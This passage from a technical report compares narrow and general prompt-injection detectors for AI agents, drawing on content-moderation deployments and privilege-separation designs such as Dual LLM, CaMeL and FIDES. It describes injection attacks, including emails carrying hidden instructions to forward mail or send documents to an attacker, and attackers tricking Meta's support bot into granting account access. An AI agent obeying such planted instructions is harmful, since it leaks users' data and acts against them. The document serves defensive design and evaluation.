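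Mo and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to a team that can't keep its old data, for example because it has to delete customers' emails. Even then, their router needs old examples. A router that follows fixed rules doesn't, so a builder can add a detector for chat messages without changing the email detector or the rule that routes emails to it. After retraining, a model router can send old threats to the wrong expert, so the builder has to retest every domain even if the experts are frozen.

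### A seller's case for narrow detectors

Protect AI, which sells narrow detectors, made the commercial case for them in *Specialized Models Beat Single LLMs for AI Security* (2025). The company, since bought by Palo Alto Networks, divides its detectors by threat, such as injection, toxic language and personal data, so its argument applies only indirectly to dividing them by channel.

Protect AI says small, focused models allow faster updates. It is mainly comparing them with large language models, which take longer to train. Sangfor updates its general guard to detect a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand. In a 16-hour update, people spend about two hours confirming the threat and preparing examples, software takes eight to generate and check data, and training takes the remaining six. A narrower model could shorten only the training.

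The company also says that updating detectors independently avoids regressions. This leaves the other detectors unchanged, but the updated one can still get worse. Version 2 of Protect AI's own injection detector flagged far more harmless AgentDojo outputs than version 1 did. On τ-bench, Liu found that the share of tasks with at least one false alarm rose from 6.8% with version 1 to 80.3% with version 2. Protect AI hadn't trained either version on agent data, so its tests might not have revealed the problem.

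Separate thresholds are useful, but a general guard can have them too, and they can't fix a detector that ranks items badly. In Biswas's tests on emails and tables, version 2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents and missed 65% to 69% of the injections. Its AUC was between 0.42 and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, so changing the threshold would not have made it useful there.

A stronger argument for narrow detectors is that their failures are isolated. If an update breaks the email detector, the web detector still works, but a bad update to a general guard affects every channel. Crashes are less of a concern, because a builder can run several copies of a general guard. A builder can also limit the damage from a bad update by trying the new version on a small share of traffic first.

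Protect AI is probably right that drift is easier to spot in a narrow detector. Leong's monitor, described earlier, raised far more false alarms on mixed content than on uniform traffic. A builder with a general guard can get much of the same benefit by tracking the guard's scores separately for each channel.

The claimed savings come mostly from the models' size. *Persona Guardrail* describes a team that chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general model, for a production guard. The model took a median of 95 milliseconds and let through 99% to 100% of harmless requests. A 3B model took 81 milliseconds but let through only 49% to 67%. Protect AI reports an F1 of 0.97 for its own type of classifier and 0.81 for a 1.5B language model, but doesn't describe the test data.

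### Guards that read a written policy

A conventional detector infers its rules from thousands of labeled examples, so changing a rule requires new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, that take a written policy along with each item. They reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and the builder can change a rule by editing the policy text.

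OpenAI developed the method for an internal tool, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The tool is slow, so small classifiers first select the content it should review in areas such as biology and self-harm. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the models on several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every verdict is right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for the internal tool. This measure is strict, because a model that judged each of ten policies correctly 92.6% of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 46%. On two public moderation benchmarks, both models had F1 scores of 79 to 83. OpenAI says classifiers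 trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than these models.

In *PolicyGuard*, Park, Kim and Shim (2026) tested the smaller model on a task closer to agents, screening what users type to coding agents for passwords, confidential information and attempts to manipulate the guard. (Their system is unrelated to the PolicyGuard model that Pham and colleagues tested.) The researchers, who work for Amazon and OpenAI, wrote a 106-line policy and spent about 15 minutes refining it. On 927 new prompts, the guard caught 355 of the 368 it should have stopped (96.5%) and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 559 (3.0%).

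The median check took 0.67 seconds, and one in twenty took 2.4 seconds or more. Waiting for checks on 20 tool outputs, one after another, would delay an agent by about 13 seconds at the median speed. *Steering LLM Viewpoints through Fabricated Evidence Injection* (2026) measured 0.45 seconds and about $0.001 per response for gpt-oss-safeguard on one A100 graphics processor. At that price, checking 1,000 items a day would cost about $365 a year. *Jev-Guard* (2026), an action check that uses an editable tree of policies, is faster, at about 0.24 seconds per review. It was 92% accurate overall but no better than guessing on one test involving pairs of code functions.

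Editing a policy is quick, but the builder still has to test the result, because a guard may keep enforcing a deleted rule. *LPG* (2026) deleted the rule that an unsafe item broke, which should have made the item acceptable. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to read policies, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed it in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The test didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard.

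Complicated policies are even harder to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules a conversation broke, using policies of about 20 rules each. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or conditions, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. These figures understate the accuracy of a guard that only has to block or pass, because it can get some rules wrong and still reach the right verdict. But they suggest keeping policies short, with few exceptions.

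Changing the model also requires a full retest. Park and colleagues gave the same policy to three other models, which caught 64.1%, 86.4% and 89.7% of the prompts they should have stopped. The policy's wording also affects the results. The original model caught 92.7%, with 1.3% false positives, when the same policy was rewritten as structured data.

There is also little evidence on how well these guards resist injection themselves. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make the models say a forbidden phrase. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. The test used chat, which OpenAI doesn't recommend for these models, so a builder should repeat it with hostile emails and web pages as the content to classify.

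For the office assistant, a builder could give one model four policies, one for each channel. Editing the email policy can't change verdicts on code, because the code check still uses the same model and the same policy. The year's 12 attacks would then need 24 policy edits and 24 channel tests, the same counts as for narrow detectors, but no retraining. A new version of the model would still require tests on all four channels.

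### Learning from past verdicts

A guard can also improve without retraining by storing its past decisions. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an action check that combines fixed rules with a language model judge. When the judge finds a dangerous action with a recognisable pattern, such as a command that deletes a whole disk, the system writes a rule for it. Other actions are dangerous only because of their purpose or destination, so the system stores those cases and shows them to the judge when a similar action comes up.

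In a simulation, the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%, and accuracy on the cases that rules couldn't settle rose from 71% to 80%. The system didn't block any harmless actions, though it could still issue a warning or refer them for human review.

The stored verdicts have to be right, since one mistake can lead to others. When Yang stored every verdict, accuracy improved by only about 2 points. Storing a case only when two judges agreed raised accuracy from 70% to 84%, and the share of correct cases in the memory from 70% to 97%. Sangfor similarly has a person confirm each new threat to make its training data harder to poison.

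*JailbreaksOverTime* proposes retraining a detector on its own labels, because human labels are expensive. This is risky for injection detectors, which often assign scores close to zero to the attacks they miss. Those attacks would enter the training data labelled as safe, even if the builder discarded every example the detector was unsure about.

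## What content moderation deployments show

Social platforms also screen text and images from strangers, and they have had to decide how many models to use. Several started with a separate classifier for each language or policy and later moved to broader models. The OpenAI, Jigsaw and Google systems below date from 2021 to 2024, so their accuracy results are less useful now than how the teams organised the work.

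### One model for eight policies

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that OpenAI built to screen the inputs and outputs of its language models. One small language model reads the text, and eight separate output heads score it for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment and three severe subcategories, such as threats against a group. The team also tried a single, deeper output network that produced all eight scores, but it needed more parameters and the categories interfered with one another more. The paper gives no figures for the difference.

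The choice of training data made a large difference. This table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages a detector's precision over all detection rates and is 1 for a perfect detector. All test items came from OpenAI's own traffic.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 synthetic | Plus 60,000 from OpenAI's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
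| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Real traffic contained few violations to learn from, with only 0.04% of sampled prompts involving self-harm. The team therefore used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label next. In one experiment, the model scored 500,000 items. The team labelled about 2,000 of them, a mix of random items, high-scoring items and items with scores near 0.5, then retrained the model and repeated the process. About 40% of the items chosen this way broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen items.

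Active learning would help less with injection. The best improvement for any category was about 22-fold. If attacks are as rare as Nakibly and Babo found on GitHub, one in 3.3 million, that would yield only one attack in 150,000 labelled items. The method also favours items that the detector already scores as suspicious, but many missed injections score close to zero. A builder can collect harmless examples from live traffic but will have to plant most of the attacks.

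OpenAI's model also learned a misleading cue from its mix of training sources. It gave high hate scores to text containing "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were short tweets. A general guard trained on injected emails and clean web pages could similarly learn to score emails as suspicious. Its training data needs both injected and clean examples from every channel.

OpenAI later extended the design to images with its omni-moderation model, which scores both text and images for several kinds of harm (*Advancing Content Moderation*, 2024).

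### One model for many languages

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, runs a free service called Perspective that scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was processing 500 million requests a day by February 2021. At the time, Perspective used models trained separately on individual languages.

Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe a single model for all languages. It reads raw bytes, the numbers that computers use to store characters, so it needs no fixed vocabulary and copes better with misspellings. These are AUC scores on comments from Perspective's own traffic:

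| Language | Old single-language model | Multilingual BERT, 235M | New multilingual model, 268M |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
| Russian | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.907 |
| Arabic | – | 0.762 | 0.908 |
| Japanese | – | 0.649 | 0.896 |
| Korean | – | 0.855 | 0.916 |
| Average of 12 languages | – | 0.840 | 0.919 |

Jigsaw's new multilingual model can be compared with the old single-language models only in English and Russian, where it did about as well. Its large gains in Arabic and Japanese are over another multilingual model, so they come from a better design rather than from merging languages. Jigsaw didn't train a separate model of the new type for each language, which would have been the fair test of merging. Still, using one model had a considerable practical benefit, since it brought ten more languages up to Jigsaw's standard for release.

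The evidence for merging is stronger on comments that mix languages. Lees and colleagues collected comments in which at least two languages each made up a quarter or more of the text. On these comments, the old models had an AUC of 0.716 and the new one had 0.902. To use the old models, the researchers first had to identify each comment's main language, and they used the English model if Perspective didn't support that language. The old models therefore lost some accuracy to routing and some to missing languages. Detectors split by channel would have the same routing problem with an email that contains a code sample.

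Good averages also hid specific failures. In Korean and Japanese, the new model had overall scores of about 0.9, but its AUC was 0.5 or less, no better than guessing, when it had to rank toxic sentences above harmless ones containing the word for "homosexual". Even testing a general guard on each channel may miss a failure that affects only one kind of message.

Jigsaw introduced the new model cautiously, launching it in December 2021 for only the ten new languages. It kept the existing languages on their old models and planned to move them later. Lees and colleagues report that having one model for several languages made the service much simpler to maintain. The median response time was about 200 milliseconds.

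Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers users no direct help with moving to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who use such tools for measurement. A builder who rents a general guard could lose it in the same way, on every channel at once. A replacement's scores will mean something different, so the builder would have to reset every threshold. Keeping the labelled test items for each channel would make the change much easier.

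### Cheap filters in front of large models

Large models can judge difficult content but cost too much to run on everything a platform receives. A cascade puts a cheap filter first and sends only what the filter selects to the large model:

cost per item = filter's cost + share passed on × large model's cost

As with a router, the detection rate is the share of violations passed to the large model multiplied by the share of those it catches.

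A web agent's builder could use a small detector costing $0.18 per 1,000 pages to choose 2.5% of pages for a frontier model to check. Chen and colleagues reported frontier model prices of $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000 pages, so this cascade would cost between $0.65 and $4.70 per 1,000 pages. If the detector sends 90% of attacks to the frontier model, which catches 97% of those, the cascade catches 87%, and a better frontier model could raise that to at most 90%.

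Google's advertising business reduced the work further by grouping similar items. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, first filtered the ads and removed duplicates, then clustered the rest. A large model reviewed one ad from each cluster, and the software applied that verdict to the others in the cluster. The system cut reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and found twice as many violations as an earlier model that wasn't a language model. Clustering worked better when the similarity measure combined different media, such as text and images, than when it used only one.

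Sharing verdicts this way would be risky for an agent. An attacker could copy a common newsletter and change one sentence, and the altered email might receive the original's "safe" verdict. A builder can safely reuse a verdict for an exact copy if the detector's answer depends only on the content.

TikTok's more recent cascade, *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), keeps a bank of videos that represent known risks. The filter compares each new video with the bank and passes on the 2.5% that are similar enough. A large model then examines each of these with a prompt for the relevant policy and answers yes or no, so one model can apply many policies. The software converts the model's scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability, much as OpenGuardrails does.

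| Model, tested on 50,000 videos that passed the filter | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Older video classifier | 36.8 |
| Large model with no moderation training | 31.3 |
| Large model trained on moderation decisions | 61.3 |

The large model did worse than the older classifier until TikTok trained it for the task. That training needed only 2% as much human-labelled data as the older classifier needed. The labelled videos had the same mix of content as those reaching the large model in the live system, which probably helped.

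In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the cascade increased automatic actions by an average of 41%, with gains ranging from 22% to 66%. Precision improved by 19%. Wang and colleagues put the cascade's computation at 1.5% of what the large model would need to examine every video. They don't explain why this figure is lower than the share of videos that reach the large model, which is 2.5%.

These tests can't measure how many violations the filter discards, because all 50,000 videos had already passed it. If 0.1% of the discarded videos broke the rules, the filter would miss 97,500 violations a day on a platform that receives 100 million videos daily. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss violations. A builder can measure how many by sending a random sample of discarded items to the large model. Injections are much rarer, so it is more practical to plant known attacks and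 count how many the filter passes on.

A cascade of this kind also reduces false alarms, because the platform acts only when both stages flag the content, rather than when any one of several detectors does. Claude Code's two-stage action check likewise gets fewer false alarms in exchange for more misses.

### Meta's change of direction

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes in enforcing its rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since this effort began. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) links further progress to "more targeted deployment of automated systems". Meta had also concentrated its proactive enforcement on illegal and severe content. A platform that removes less will make fewer wrongful removals even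 if its detectors are no better, so the 75% reduction doesn't measure an improvement in the detectors.

Meta then expanded automation again with large models. In May 2025 it said these models were starting to outperform people "for select policy areas", as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported. In March 2026 it announced it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on new AI systems. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirms that these systems are built on large language models.

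The early results covered several narrow tasks. According to Meta (2026), the systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Each day, they also stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts that no review team had caught. Meta says the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages.

Some of the gains came from combining clues. In one case, someone logged in to an account from a new location, changed its password and edited its profile. Each step looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the system flagged the combination as a takeover. In another, it detected a fake shop by considering a genuine logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address together. These two examples don't show how often the system catches such cases, but they suggest why a guard that sees several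 sources together might catch an attack split between an email and a web page.

Average gains were more modest. Meta says large models make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The gains for sexual solicitation were far larger, so those for other policies must be much smaller, and performance may be worse on some. A builder replacing several detectors with one general guard should expect similar variation between channels.

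Meta's comparison is also with human reviewers. Its figures don't show how one large model compares with a set of specialised classifiers, so they offer only indirect support for a general guard.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites a Financial Times report that AI already handled half of Meta's review work and would handle 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder, covering the same report, applies the 90% figure only to some types of content. It also reports that Meta expects to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason for the change.

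By November, some Meta staff were describing the change as a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the Guardian the systems misunderstand nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams have only half their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta rejects this account and points to its test results. Both accounts could be right, because a model can improve on average and still judge posts poorly in supported languages with little traffic.

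Cutting human reviewers may also reduce the supply of new training data. Meta's models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. TikTok is also cutting human moderators as it moves to AI-first moderation, according to Elton's (2026) *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

### How Meta measures its mistakes

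Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. About nine in every hundred enforcement actions on Facebook were therefore mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) uses a different measure for late 2025, and says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. The two are compatible:

share of content wrongly removed = share removed × (1 − precision)

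At 91% precision, 9% of removals are mistakes, so wrongly removing 0.1% of content would mean removing about 1.1% of it in total. Users produce hundreds of billions of items a quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million wrongly removed items.

To estimate precision, Meta has people label a sample of its decisions. Sometimes two people review the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Changes to this labelling can alter the results. The measured share of nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025, and Meta attributes the rise to changes in reviewer training and workflow that affected labelling.

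This makes one of the better results for large models harder to interpret. Between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits large models deployed "to close enforcement gaps". But it had announced in March that AI tools would help measure violations in its next reports, so the change in method may explain part of the drop. If the measuring model shares the enforcing model's weaknesses, both will miss the same posts. For this reason, builders who use a language model to label test items for a guard should have people check a sample of the labels.

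The phrase "close enforcement gaps" also suggests that Meta added large models to existing systems in this area before replacing them. That resembles using a general guard as a fallback behind narrow detectors. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a new system replaces existing ones only after consistently outperforming them in every test.

Automated systems can also fail suddenly. Meta says a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. It doesn't say whether the fault was in a model or in the software around it.

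### Where narrow systems remain

Child protection still uses specialised tools. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent more than 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, over 2 million were about photos and videos people had shared or re-shared, and more than 660,000 were about inappropriate interactions with children.

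Software can find copies of known images by computing a short code, or fingerprint, from each file and comparing it with the fingerprints of files that people have already confirmed as illegal. This matching takes little computation and rarely flags an innocent file, but it can't recognise a new image or a predatory conversation, which require a model that can interpret them.

An agent's builder could match known attacks in the same way. This would be worth doing because it costs almost nothing, but it would catch less than it does with illegal photos. People circulate copies of an illegal photo because they value the photo itself, while an attacker doesn't need any particular wording and can have a language model rewrite an injection for each target.

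MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports that Meta also has a new language model for one narrow child-safety problem, ads that look harmless but are suspected of secretly directing people to illegal content. A large model can therefore be used for a specialised job, in this case one where a miss would be especially serious.

Local knowledge can be another reason for a specialist. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a small moderation model that the Singapore government offers to its services. In one example, it flags unsafe requests in Singaporean slang and acronyms that get past both a chatbot's training and OpenAI's moderation model. One example doesn't establish a detection rate, but it shows a gap that an overseas supplier has little reason to test for. A company whose documents are full of internal abbreviations might need a specialist for the same reason, or it could add examples of those documents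 to a general guard's training data.

### How far the comparison with agents holds

A platform can limit the damage from a miss by removing the post later. For an agent, the damage may be complete as soon as it acts. A simple formula captures the difference:

expected harm = miss rate × share of the damage done before someone intervenes

Suppose a content platform and an AI agent each use a detector that misses 20% of hostile items. On the platform, users report the missed posts and moderators remove them after a tenth of the views they would have received, so 2% of the potential harm occurs. If the agent immediately acts on each missed injection, for example by sending a password to a stranger, the full 20% occurs. Its detector would have to miss only 2% of attacks to limit harm as well as the platform does. These figures are invented, but they show why a miss rate that is acceptable in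 moderation may be far too high for an agent.

Users also help platforms find what the detectors miss. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them and the other 13 million or so after a report. Nobody is likely to report an injection hidden in a web page's metadata, because the agent's user never sees it.

False alarms are also harder to notice in agents than in content moderation. People whose posts disappear can appeal, and outside bodies may scrutinize how platforms moderate. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), for example, announces research into how platforms should use large models while protecting free expression. When an agent's guard discards a customer's email, the customer probably won't find out, and the user may not either unless the software lists what it discarded. A builder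 therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a guard is accurate.

Moderation policies mostly concern what content means to the people who see it, but whether a text is an injection can depend on who wrote it, as with the notes to agents on GitHub. A model's success at detecting hate speech or nudity is therefore poor evidence that it will detect injections.

An incident at Meta shows that mistakes are more serious when an AI system can act. Meta's AI support assistant can reset passwords as well as answer questions. According to Hutchinson, attackers tricked a Meta support bot into giving them access to Instagram accounts they didn't own, affecting about 20,000 accounts. A moderation model fooled in the same way would have left up a bad post, which Meta could have removed later. The attackers dealt with the bot directly, so this wasn't indirect prompt injection.

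The lesson about training data applies to agents at least as strongly as to platforms. OpenAI's classifier improved greatly once it had examples from its own traffic, and Liu's replay tests showed a similar dependence on familiar formats. Jigsaw's result on mixed languages also applies to agents, because it came from removing a routing step that agents face whenever one kind of content contains another. That result supports using a general guard at least for mixed items, whatever narrow detectors the builder also uses.

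Cascades carry over less well to agents. TikTok's filter saves money by letting 97.5% of videos skip the large model, and an attacker would try to get malicious content into that group. A safer design for an agent uses the small model to block obvious attacks instead of to clear content, and sends everything else that an outsider could have written to the large model. Only content that no outsider can influence skips both models.

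An office assistant also has much less reason to economise on checks than a video platform. At gpt-oss-safeguard's price of about $0.001 per check, checking the assistant's 1,000 items a day costs $1. Checking 100 million videos a day at the same price would cost $100,000, and the real figure would be higher because video costs more to process than text. A company running thousands of agents might still need a cascade, but a builder with one agent can often afford to have a capable guard read everything.

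Meta is automating most of its review work but still leaves some decisions to people, including reports to law enforcement and final rulings on appeals over disabled accounts. A mistake in either can do serious harm. Agent developers have the same reason to require human approval before a payment or deletion that can't be undone.

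## Matching the guards to the agent's privileges

Human approval limits the damage after a detector misses an injection. Privilege separation can do the same without a person by splitting an agent into parts, so that the part reading untrusted content cannot take consequential actions. The split changes how much damage each miss can do, and therefore which detectors are worth building.

### From OpenSSH to AI agents

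The idea comes from operating systems. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely. Until then, a process with full control of the machine handled each connection, so a programming error almost anywhere in it could give an outsider that control. Provos and colleagues split the work between two processes. An unprivileged process reads everything that arrives from the network. A privileged one, the monitor, performs the few operations that need special rights, and only when the unprivileged process requests them.

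They assumed that an attacker could take over the unprivileged process completely, so the design's safety depends on what that process may request. It can have the monitor sign data with the server's private key, for example, but it never receives the key. Some requests are valid only once or only at a certain stage of the login, and the monitor shuts down if it receives an invalid one.

After the split, two thirds of the code ran without privileges. The new design would have limited the damage from several known flaws, including one in a third-party compression library. Provos and colleagues changed only about 2% of the existing code, and an uncompressed login took 0.774 seconds instead of 0.767.

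Willison (2023) proposed a similar split for language models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model has the controller fetch the email, store it as `VAR1`, and pass `VAR1` to the quarantined model to summarise. The controller stores the summary as `VAR2` and displays it to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions hidden in the email never reach it.

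As the one exception, Willison lets the quarantined model return a choice from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this exception to numbers and yes-or-no answers. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The paper also limits the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

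### Tracking where values came from

A fixed plan can still go wrong if an attacker controls the values in it. Google DeepMind identified this flaw in the two-model pattern while developing a system called CaMeL, as Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. When the quarantined model extracts the address, an instruction in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

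In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan as a short program before the system reads anything untrusted. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. It checks a rule before each tool call, such as one that allows email only to trusted recipients. The address in this example came from the notes, so the system asks the user to approve it unless the address is already on a trusted list.

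Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, puts two labels on each piece of data. One records whether it is trusted and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the labels combine too:

combined data is trusted only if every part is trusted

readers of combined data = people allowed to read every part

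If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. FIDES hides a value from the planning model only when reading it would make the model's context less trusted. The model can still read the value, but policy may then block consequential actions for the rest of the task.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build such agents. In all six, untrusted input that the agent has read must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The simplest agent picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. Others fix a list of tool calls in advance, use Willison's two models, or write a program as CaMeL does.

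Another pattern gives each document its own reader. If the task is to find this month's invoices, each reader answers yes or no about one file, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly counted as an invoice. The remaining pattern removes the user's request from the context before the agent writes its answer, in case the user has pasted in hostile text.

A builder who can't redesign the agent can still remove one of its privileges. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits an unsupervised agent to at most two of three privileges in any session: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating externally.

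An email assistant usually has all three. Its builder could let it read mail only from trusted senders, test it without real private data, or require approval before it writes to anyone new. Meta warns that following the rule isn't enough, because users may approve requests without reading them and an injection can still put false information in the agent's answer.

### An email task, step by step

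Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. Suppose one email also contains an instruction to forward the user's mail to a stranger. With FIDES, the task could run as follows:

1. The planner, which has seen only the user's request, calls the mail tool. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and gives the planner their names.
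2. The planner asks an isolated reader model whether any of the emails requests a meeting. The reader can answer only yes or no.
3. The planner looks at the answer. A yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward mail.
4. If the answer is yes, the planner has the reader extract the date, time and participants in a fixed format. These details stay in a variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, and the software checks the call against its policy before running it.

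The injected instruction reaches only the reader, which has no mail tool. It could still make the reader report a meeting that nobody requested, or add the attacker to the participants. If the calendar sends invitations automatically, the attacker would receive one. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the yes-or-no answer is untrusted, but suggest a policy that accepts it because it can carry so little information.

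A narrow email detector fits between the first two steps. This reader receives only email, so a fixed rule can choose the detector, and the builder can set its threshold using only harmless email. An attached document would go to a document reader with its own detector. A missed attack does relatively little harm here because the reader can return only a few kinds of value.

An action check fits at the last step, where it compares the proposed calendar event with the user's request. One general guard can do this for every channel, as Claude Code's action check does. Kachuee and colleagues prefer ordinary code for any rule that code can enforce, and here code could check that every participant is already in the user's contacts. The guard model would then only have to judge whether the event matches the request.

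Even this guard might receive hostile text if the attacker wrote the event's title. The builder could show the guard only the title's length and label, but the guard then couldn't detect a scam in the title.

The software also has to run exactly what the guard approved. The system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) ties each approval to the exact bytes of a command and lets the agent use the approval only once. On a benchmark of 313 cases, it cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of legitimate actions.

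### The cost in completed tasks

Separation cost OpenSSH very little because a login needs only a few privileged operations, all known in advance. An agent's next step often depends on what an email says. Costa and colleagues measured the effect on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The attack counts below leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the last four columns show tasks completed when there was no attack:

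| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Policy checks stopped every attack even in the ordinary agent, but the agent's average completion rate across the four environments fell from 84% to 42%. Hiding untrusted values raised that to 50%. Some of FIDES's failures came from GPT-4o's errors, such as confusing variable names. OpenAI's o1 completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so a current one would probably do better. Other failures are harder to avoid, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow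 its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent.

Labelling was also easier in the test than it would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but someone building an agent has to work out which fields a stranger could write to.

Google DeepMind says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo's security problem. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that defences such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on that benchmark by up to 30%.

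They also argue that comparing these systems with an unprotected agent is unfair, because a careful company would have that agent ask a person before every consequential action. When they counted only tasks completed without asking anyone, an ordinary agent using OpenAI's o3-mini finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Prudentia builds on FIDES but tells the planner the policies, so the planner can avoid steps that would need approval.

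Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of content instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of ten. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

WASP plants attacks in simulated Reddit and GitLab pages. These attacks diverted ordinary agents in 15% to 61% of tests, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which never had to ask for approval. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner didn't need to read any untrusted text.

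Another 2026 system, *Bounded Agents*, also stopped every AgentDojo attack in a comparison with an earlier defence called Progent. The paper reports that the system completed 86.7% of workspace tasks under attack but only 58.8% of banking tasks, even with simulated human approval for some actions. Each environment needed its own action classifier and restrictions, so a builder would have to repeat some of the work for each new use.

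Fixing bugs is particularly hard to plan in advance because each discovery affects the next step. In *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads the untrusted bug report and sends short hints to another, which can run commands but never sees the report. Hu and colleagues assume that hijacking a leading model takes a fairly long message, so the software limits the length of each hint and scans the hint with an off-the-shelf injection detector. They report high task completion and no successful attacks. The detector could be quite narrow, since it reads only short hints, whatever channel the original content came from.

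### Working out the expected loss

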